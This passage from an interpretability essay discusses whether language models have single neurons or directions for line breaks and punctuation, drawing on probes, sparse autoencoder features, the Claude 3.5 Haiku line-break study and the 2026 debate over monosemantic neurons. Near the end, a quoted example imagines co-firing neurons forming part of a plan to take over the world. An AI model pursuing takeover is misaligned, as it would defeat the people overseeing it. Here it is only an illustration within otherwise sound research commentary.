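| 25 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 400 | 4.0 | 97.7% |
| 768 | 5.5 | 99.7% |

One coordinate alone does barely better than chance, but all 768 together are nearly perfect. For a class that makes up 2% of tokens, even 99.7% accuracy gives a precision of only 88%. Real coordinates don't vary independently, so a combination can do better or worse than this.

As in the rotation example, a feed-forward neuron can compute such a combination, so the model could have a signature neuron for a class without a signature coordinate. The model can also use the direction without such a neuron.

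### Sparse autoencoder features

We can look for a direction with a probe if we already know which class we want. A sparse autoencoder instead searches for useful directions without labels. It is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations, while leaving the language model itself unchanged. A common form is

z = ReLU(W_e (h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_d z + b

where h is the activation vector, z is a much longer list of numbers, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h. W_e and W_d are matrices, and b and c are lists of constants. Training rewards a close match between ĥ and h, but it also pushes most of the entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is called a feature. Its column in W_d is a direction in the model's activations, and its value says how much of that direction to add.

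A feature is part of the autoencoder and reads a weighted sum of many channels. It closely resembles a neuron in that it has a value for every token and is usually off. A feature that fired on every line break and nothing else would show that line breaks are easy to read from the whole vector, but it would not identify a signature channel.

Neuronpedia, the website with the five labels for neuron 584, has many features with labels about whitespace or punctuation. GPT-4o mini wrote these four:

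- In the first layer of Pythia-70M, Neuronpedia lists a feature for "the presence of whitespace characters or line breaks".
- In layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia has one for sequences of line breaks, spaces "and certain punctuation".
- In layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, the label on Neuronpedia is "a sequence of whitespace characters between text segments".
- In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia describes a feature as "punctuation marks or whitespace characters in the text".

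A label can be a poor guide to what a feature detects, as the two Gemma features show. Neuronpedia ran both on about 3.1 million tokens. The layer 8 feature fired on 0.501% of them, or roughly 16,000 tokens, which is a plausible rate for gaps between passages. The layer 32 feature's rate rounds to 0.000%, so it fired on at most about 15 tokens. It can't be a general detector of punctuation or whitespace, because ordinary text of that length contains far more of both.

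### Seventeen features for the ends of sentences

Large autoencoders often have many features for what looks like one thing. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, present a tool for browsing features and demonstrate it on 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature based on the 16 contexts that activated it most strongly. Their appendix lists 17 features in a punctuation group, nearly all related to the ends of sentences or clauses.

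| Feature | What it responds to, according to the label |
|---|---|
| 3618 | full stops at the ends of sentences |
| 13631 | full stops at the ends of sentences |
| 12378 | the same, plus some tokens just after a full stop or decimal point |
| 27755 | a full stop or ellipsis, especially before phrases like "In addition" |
| 28223 | full stops, colons after speakers' names and opening quotation marks |
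| 22970 | ends of sentences, plus small words such as "to" at the start of a clause |

Two further features mark boundaries between sections or list items, mainly in medical text, and another group covers bullets, arrows and similar symbols.

These labels come only from top examples, so they share the weaknesses of neuron labels. Features 3618 and 13631 may differ in ways that don't show up in 16 contexts. In a group called "Markers", 16 of the 21 labels mention double angle brackets, often as the thing the feature responds to. The prompt to GPT-5 mini used these brackets to mark the token on which the feature was active, so most of the group's labels probably describe the researchers' marks instead of the original text.

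### Why an autoencoder splits full stops

Even with perfect labels, the number of features might reflect the autoencoder more than the model. Larger autoencoders tend to replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. Training an autoencoder to keep few features active is enough to cause this.

Suppose the model adds one vector of length 1 at every full stop, and a second, perpendicular vector of length 1 at every full stop that ends a sentence. An autoencoder could use one feature for each vector. At the end of a sentence, both features would be active with a value of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two vectors could represent both with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder's penalty is therefore smaller if it has one feature for sentence-final full stops and another for the rest, even though the model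 in this example represents all full stops along one shared direction.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a more general version of this, in which training favours features that can switch off without restricting the others. The features "full stop" and "sentence-final full stop" don't meet this condition, because when the first is off, the second must be off too.

A related effect, feature absorption, makes a broad feature look unreliable. Once a narrower feature covers sentence-final full stops, the general full-stop feature may stop firing on them, which lowers its recall. The model may therefore have a direction that represents all full stops even if no single feature fires on all of them. A linear probe is the better test for such a direction.

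Larger autoencoders do not necessarily find simpler features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) swapped groups of similar features between autoencoders of different sizes and found that some features in the larger one combined several from the smaller one, rather than refining just one. This is evidence against the idea that a big enough autoencoder would find the model's basic parts, and it gives some researchers a reason to go back to studying neurons.

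### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

The most detailed study of line breaks in any language model started from features like these and went on to describe curves in the model's activations. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. Old emails and court rulings often have this format.

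The model isn't given the number of characters in each token, which makes the task harder than it looks. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". It has 42 characters, so " aluminum" doesn't fit and the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is " tin", which fits.

To test Haiku, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. The calculation has five main steps.

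The embeddings contain some information about each token's length. Several attention heads in the first layer then estimate how many characters the current token is from the last line break. Each head attends to the line break for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, which gives a rough token count. The head converts this count to characters at about four per token, with a correction for long and short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

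**Storing the count.** The researchers first found ten features that are each active over a range of character counts, such as about 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. They then averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors. Six directions captured 95% of the variation between these vectors. Within those six dimensions, the vectors form a twisting curve, somewhat like a spiral staircase, and a token's position along the curve represents its count. The researchers call such a curve a one-dimensional manifold because a single number specifies a point on it.

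**Storing the line width.** At each line break, the vector holds the length of the line that has just ended, on another curve.

Certain attention heads rotate the curve that represents the current character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. One head is not enough, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters are left. The model uses about three of these heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Their summed output represents the number of characters remaining on a curve that needs only two dimensions.

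Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. The errors arise partly because the model can't always guess the next word.

### What the interventions changed

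When the next token was a line break, removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer hurt the model's predictions much more than removing a random subspace of the same size. Predictions of other tokens hardly changed.

In a more precise test, the researchers changed the count that the model was using in the "aluminum" example. They subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different count c:

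new vector = old vector − average for the true count + average for c

The researchers swapped only the part of the vector inside the six-dimensional space, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers. This was enough to make the model switch between a line break and the word. The same kind of swap worked in the two-dimensional space for the characters remaining. These results are strong evidence that the model uses these curves, and much more specific evidence than deleting a neuron and seeing whether the predictions get worse.

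The researchers also misled the model by changing its input text rather than its activations. In records of changes to code, the string "@@" can mark a point where the count should restart. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, keeping the line length the same, some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model became much less likely to predict a line break. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect. The pairs that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly common in code, such as ">>" and "}}".

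### Why not count on one channel?

The line-length cell in Karpathy and colleagues' LSTM shows that a single unit can count characters. In Haiku, a weighted sum of the coordinates after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. This fit does not establish that the model stores the count as a single number, and Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues made little progress when they began with probes of this kind.

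Normalisation is one problem with storing a count as a single number. Suppose one coordinate equals the count, and the rest of the vector has a length of 10. The value the next layer receives depends on that coordinate's share of the vector's total length.

| Count | Coordinate's share of the vector's length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0995 |
| 2 | 0.1961 |
| 149 | 0.99776 |
| 150 | 0.99779 |

The gap between the counts 1 and 2 is about 3,000 times the gap between 149 and 150. Smaller steps would make the gaps more even, but then all neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. On a curve through several dimensions, the vectors can all have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions.

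The other problem is comparing the count with the line width. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying vectors, so if the count and the width were each a single number, the head could only multiply them, after scaling or shifting. A count of 45 would then get a higher score with a width of 100 than with a width of 50, although the line is much closer to full at 50.

A circle solves this. Place each number n at an angle of 2n degrees, and have the head rotate the count forward by 10 degrees, which is 5 characters. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the rotated count and the width:

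- Count 45, width 50: cos(0°) = 1
- Count 25, width 50: cos(40°) = 0.77
- Count 45, width 100: cos(100°) = −0.17

The score is highest when exactly 5 characters remain, whatever the line width. Haiku's curve has more dimensions than a circle, which makes the peak sharper.

These arguments apply to quantities with many possible values. Whether the current token is a line break has only two, so one channel could represent it. The study therefore doesn't rule out a line-break neuron in Haiku, but such a neuron would have to respond to line breaks even though the vector there also varies with the length of the line before. The researchers also found features that depend on how many characters were left when a line ended early. These features help predict the next word, which is probably too long to have fitted in that space.

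All of these could easily get the label "newline". When the researchers browsed examples, they saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the differences became clear only on text with controlled line widths. Some of SmolLM2's near-duplicate full-stop features may also have different functions.

The study gives mixed evidence on feature splitting. Autoencoder-like tools of different sizes divided the counting curve into very similar ranges, so the division isn't arbitrary. But three features each covered roughly 20 to 45 characters. One was active at all line widths, another mainly on long lines, and the third mainly near the end of the line.

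### The spacing fin

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses neither neurons nor autoencoders, and instead examines which parts of a model help predict each token. The model it studies is tiny, with 3 million parameters, two layers, 16 attention heads and no feed-forward layers.

Their measure, called susceptibility, comes from changing the weights slightly in many random ways, while staying close to the trained model and favouring changes that keep its overall error low. For each head and each token in its context, they calculated

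χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the change in the model's overall error due to that head's weights, ℓ is the error on this token, and L is the average error. If changes that damage the head also make the token harder to predict, χ is negative, and the head probably helps predict that token. If they make the token easier to predict, χ is positive, and the head probably works against it.

Each token in context therefore has 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues plotted many thousands of tokens with UMAP, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together. The plot looks like a long snake, with a fin of whitespace tokens sticking out of its lower back. Most tokens in the fin come after other whitespace. Tokens further out in the fin have more whitespace tokens before them on average, and one has 665.

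UMAP can distort distances, but the trend also appears in the average susceptibilities, which don't depend on UMAP. The fin develops during training. Whitespace tokens are spread along the snake at first, and by step 9,000 some have formed a separate cluster, which later rejoins the body.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has developed a way to count whitespace tokens, possibly spread over many heads, though they don't know how it works. I think counting is plausible but not yet established. The longer a run of spaces is, the more likely another space is to follow, so a model that only became more confident as the run grew might produce a similar ordering. Changing the number of spaces stored in the model, as in the Haiku study, would be a better test.

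The fin isn't evidence about any single channel, because susceptibility measures the combined effect of all of a head's weights and doesn't use the values of individual coordinates. The model also has no feed-forward neurons that could be responsible. The whitespace token in question is the one the model has to predict, not the one it has just received. The tokenizer also matters, because it leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

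### Splitting without an autoencoder

In a follow-up, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the same measure to Pythia-14M, which does have feed-forward layers, though they again measured only the attention heads. They grouped 780,000 tokens in context by their susceptibilities and found 510 clusters. Many clusters contain the same token in a particular role:

| Token to predict | Some of the roles with separate clusters |
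|---|---|
| Full stop | end of a statement after a variable name, decimal point, abbreviation "U.S." |
| Line break | after the end of a sentence, after a closing brace in code |
| Double quotation mark | opening a quotation, closing one |
| Run of spaces | indents of 4, 8, 16 and 24 spaces |

The heads respond differently when they help predict a decimal point than when they help predict the end of a sentence. No autoencoder was involved, so the distinction between kinds of full stop isn't purely a product of autoencoders. The difference isn't very surprising, though, because the two follow different text, and it doesn't show that the model has a separate direction for each kind once it has received the full stop.

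Gordon and colleagues also compared their clusters with autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's tokens. About half the clusters (259 of 510) had a match, and most of the matching features were rarely active on other clusters.

However, the two methods divide whitespace differently. Three of the indentation clusters match the same autoencoder feature, so the autoencoder's category is broader here. The tokenizer may be part of the reason, because it has a separate token for each run length up to 24 spaces. Indents of four and eight spaces are therefore different tokens, and we expect the model to predict them somewhat differently.

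The number of clusters also may not match the number of patterns a model distinguishes. The same method found only 241 to 358 clusters in five larger Pythia models. Larger models probably don't distinguish fewer patterns, and Gordon and colleagues suggest that susceptibilities are harder to estimate in them. When they checked the original 510 clusters in the larger models, the tokens in each cluster still tended to be close together.

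## Does a single neuron have a single meaning?

Many researchers moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders because they thought most neurons were *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated things. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic argued that neurons are easier to interpret than the field had assumed. If they are right, it is more plausible that a single neuron could encode line breaks, though a neuron can have one clear meaning and still be a poor detector of a token class.

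*Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, traces the idea of polysemantic neurons to Geoffrey Hinton in the early 1980s. The later evidence it lists includes a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found about 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

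### Five concepts in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with five concepts in two neurons. We can place the concepts 72° apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. The labels here are made up.

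| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Line break | 1 | 0 |
| French text | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Chemistry | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Law | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Sport | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The next layer checks for a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adding the results. If only a line break is present, "line break" scores 1, French and sport each score 0.31, and the other two each score −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every score and replacing negative results with zero leaves only the line break. Two neurons can therefore represent five concepts if only one occurs at a time.

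At a line break in a chemistry text, the two vectors add up to (0.19, 0.59). The scores for "line break" and "chemistry" fall to 0.19. "French" scores 0.62, although the text contains no French. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

A token is hardly ever both a line break and a comma, so a network could store the two in overlapping directions without confusing them. But line breaks occur in texts on every topic, so they would constantly interfere with any topic stored in a direction that overlapped with theirs. This may lead training to keep the directions for common token classes separate from those for topics.

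A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. When we rotated two coordinates representing two concepts by 45°, each coordinate responded to both concepts, even though there were as many coordinates as concepts.

### The labels for GPT-2 XL

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron based on text that activated it. A model then guessed the neuron's activation on each token from the label alone, and the label scored well if the guesses followed the real values. Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Also in 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale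 up to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

A low score in the OpenAI project could mean that the neuron has no single meaning, that GPT-4 wrote a bad label, or that the guesses were poor. High scores weren't reliable either. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the project's best labels, and the labels still failed on many new sentences.

### Circuits made of neurons

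The first of the 2026 studies asked how many neurons a model needs for a task. To measure how well Llama 3.1 8B still chose between "is" and "are" with all but the highest-ranked parts set to their averages, Arora and colleagues calculated

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. It is m_full in the intact model, m_kept when only the chosen parts work normally, and m_none when no part does. If m_full is 4, m_none is 0 and m_kept is 3.8, faithfulness is 95%. A second measure, completeness, is based on how much of the behaviour remains when the chosen parts are set to their averages instead. Little should remain.

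How the parts were ranked made a big difference. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves each activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on another and averages the estimated effects. With it, the model still needed somewhat more neurons than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues then tried RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed at their current values. RelP scores each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by the effect of a small change in that activation in the simplified model.

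With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on choosing between "is" and "are". That is about as few units as the autoencoder needed, though still a lot for this task. The result is good evidence that researchers don't have to train an autoencoder to get a small circuit. It doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because any of the 200 could do something quite different in other texts.

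In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied what the neurons mean by asking a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful labels, and sorted those into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 questions of this kind, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

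Some of the labels fit less well. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a label that refers to words ending in "un". A group can have a clear function even if some of its neurons have broader or different labels. Since the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their labels, the other 234 are probably harder to interpret.

### V shapes and "pr"

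Cammarata, who helped propose superposition and now works at Goodfire, argues that it was the wrong explanation for the cat-and-car neuron and for most others. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. This explanation is more convincing than a label that only fits the old examples, because it predicts which new images should and shouldn't activate the neuron.

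He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the new version were. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things. If networks used superposition whenever they ran short of neurons, the smaller versions should have had more mixing. The experiment is good evidence against that idea for this kind of image model, but weaker evidence about language models.

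Cammarata proposes an alternative he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then related ones, which can end up very different from the original. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata's best example for token classes comes from a frontier language model that he doesn't name. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage on his Substack, thezvi. A neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words with "pr". The Bengali, once translated, also turned out to be related to "pr".

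This neuron arguably has one job, but it would fail a test based on tokens, because the encoded text doesn't contain the letters "pr". A line-break neuron could generalise in the same way, firing also on the HTML tag for a line break, or on the backslash and "n" that stand for one in program code. "Line break" would then be a good description of its job, even though it would often fire on tokens that aren't line breaks.

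Gong, Lai and colleagues also found in *Signal in the Noise* that the mixtures aren't random. Polysemantic features transfer between models with different architectures and training, which we wouldn't expect if each model combined concepts arbitrarily. But Gong and colleagues describe the associations as not fully intelligible, so a mixture can be systematic even if nobody can summarize it in a few words.

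### What counts as one job

A neuron's activation has a positive and a negative side, called poles. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata reports that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

As he says himself, the figures depend on what counts as one thing:

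- Weak activations tend to add related topics. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.
- Related things can count as one job or several, such as similar idioms in two languages.
- Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The tool had looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was detecting what would come next.

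The *Titanic* neuron shows why having a single job doesn't necessarily make a neuron a token detector. A neuron that fires both on line breaks and just before them might have a single job related to the ends of lines, but it would be wrong about the current token whenever it fired before a line break.

Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that is positive on line breaks and negative in chemistry texts would count as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and the two jobs may differ.

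### From 1.7% to 90%

A third figure comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and estimated that about 70% of its neurons have one main meaning. The first two figures therefore don't show that neurons became far more interpretable between 2023 and 2026.

| | 2023 labels | New audit of GPT-2 XL | Audit of Qwen3-32B |
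|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | neurons | neurons | neuron poles |
| Sample | all 307,200 | 500 at random | not stated |
| Standard | label predicts activations | one main meaning | one main job |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

The first two columns describe the same model, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from the tools and the standard. Chance can't explain the rise, because a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. At most the last 20 points could reflect a difference between the models, and some of those may come from counting poles. Mowshowitz also says that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

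We still don't know how much of the rise is due to better labels and how much to a looser standard. Scoring the new labels for the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons with the 2023 method would help separate the two.

### Testing the labels

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), applies more demanding tests to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its feed-forward neurons for each token. The paper groups a neuron's activations by the earlier parts of the model that cause them and the later parts that use them, and calls each group a mode. Two passages on different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both.

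Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. There were exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and the paper calls some neurons "genuinely polysemantic".

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons and tested them in three ways:

- Given a description, a model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
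- Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. Where the neuron was highly active, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair at best.
- Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The 95% figure wouldn't mean much for punctuation. Almost every random passage contains commas, so a test on whole passages can't show whether a neuron fires on the commas themselves. The simulation would be a much better test because it works token by token.

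Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. Whatever activates a neuron, the vector it adds to the residual stream changes only in size and sign.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It might seem polysemantic from the inputs alone, but it adds "John" in both cases. An automatic label based on its activations didn't mention John.

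Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and moving neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which addresses the concern that each layer represents concepts differently.

But we can't tell from their 1% figure whether a neuron identifies the current token. A neuron that makes a line break more likely might fire after full stops, headings and closing braces. Its output would have a single meaning, but its activation wouldn't reliably identify any of the three. Conversely, a neuron that fires only on line breaks could add a vector that combines several concepts.

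### Is the standard too loose?

Other methods find more meanings per neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to break down what activates a neuron into simple conditions, then groups conditions with similar meanings. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, it found an average of about five groups per neuron before its final refinement step. One neuron, for example, could have a group for causation and another for prepositions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because he might describe some of these groups as offshoots of one main job. But the number of meanings found depends strongly on how we divide up the activations.

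Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK reported that he found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He also worries that understanding most of what a neuron does on its own wouldn't reveal what it does in combination with others. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

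Cammarata concedes part of the first objection in his essay. He writes that the exact percentage depends on the threshold and isn't very important, and that why things share a neuron matters far more. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he calls single meaning "almost the wrong question" and prefers to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. Tigges and colleagues similarly define a neuron's role by its function in the model.

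This response is reasonable if the aim is to understand how a network works. A broad concept such as "V shape" may be what the network uses, even if people have no everyday word for it. But people may also find a unifying theme in almost anything, as annotators did with random directions in BERT. The simulation and text-writing tests guard against this better than judging whether a list of examples seems coherent.

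The response doesn't help much with token classes, though. Someone who wants to use a neuron to detect line breaks has to choose a threshold and decide what counts as a line break. These choices matter a great deal if changing either one turns a good detector into a bad one.

### One job, but a poor detector

Even a neuron whose only job concerns line breaks can fail as a signature channel.

**Weak activations on other tokens.** Suppose line breaks are 2% of tokens, and a neuron's activation is 10 on every line break, 1 on 30% of other tokens, and 0 on the rest. The neuron is a perfect line-break detector if only activations above 5 count as firing, but its precision is just 6% if any activation above zero counts.

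Later layers can also use activations below our threshold. Most of the neuron's total activation is on tokens other than line breaks. Per 100 tokens, its activations add up to 20 on line breaks and about 29 on everything else. But weak activations may have little effect on the model's predictions. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the mixture-of-experts layers, the prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That result covers all the neurons together, so a particular neuron could be an exception.

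**Missing part of the class.** Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If we describe a neuron by the highest 3% of its activations over all tokens, there is a limit to how much of a common class the description can cover:

| Token class | Assumed share of tokens | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
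| Line breaks | 2% | 100% |
| Full stops | 4% | 75% |
| Tokens with a leading space | 60% | 5% |

This limit comes from the method. If a neuron were active on every leading space, researchers would see only the strongest twentieth of its activations, so it could look as if it responded only to a few particular words. Studies that focus on strong activations therefore work much better for rare tokens than for common ones.

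Several neurons can split a class of tokens between them. Suppose ten neurons each fire on a different tenth of all line breaks and on nothing else. One fires after closing braces, another after headings, and so on. Each neuron is easy to interpret and has perfect precision, but its recall is 10% and its F1 score is 0.18. None of them is a signature channel for line breaks, even though together they detect every one.

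This kind of sharing may be more common in larger models. Cammarata finds that bigger models learn narrower neurons, much as larger image models have neurons for particular kinds of car instead of a single car neuron. Individual neurons could therefore become easier to interpret as models grow, but it could become harder to find one that covers a whole token class. If so, a small model such as GPT-2 small may be a better place to look for a general line-break neuron than a frontier model. Line breaks could be an exception, because they vary much less than cars.

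Combining neurons usually makes a better detector than using one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can combine many signals, including weak ones. A keyword search of the input already finds line breaks perfectly, so the reason to look for a line-break neuron is to understand the model.
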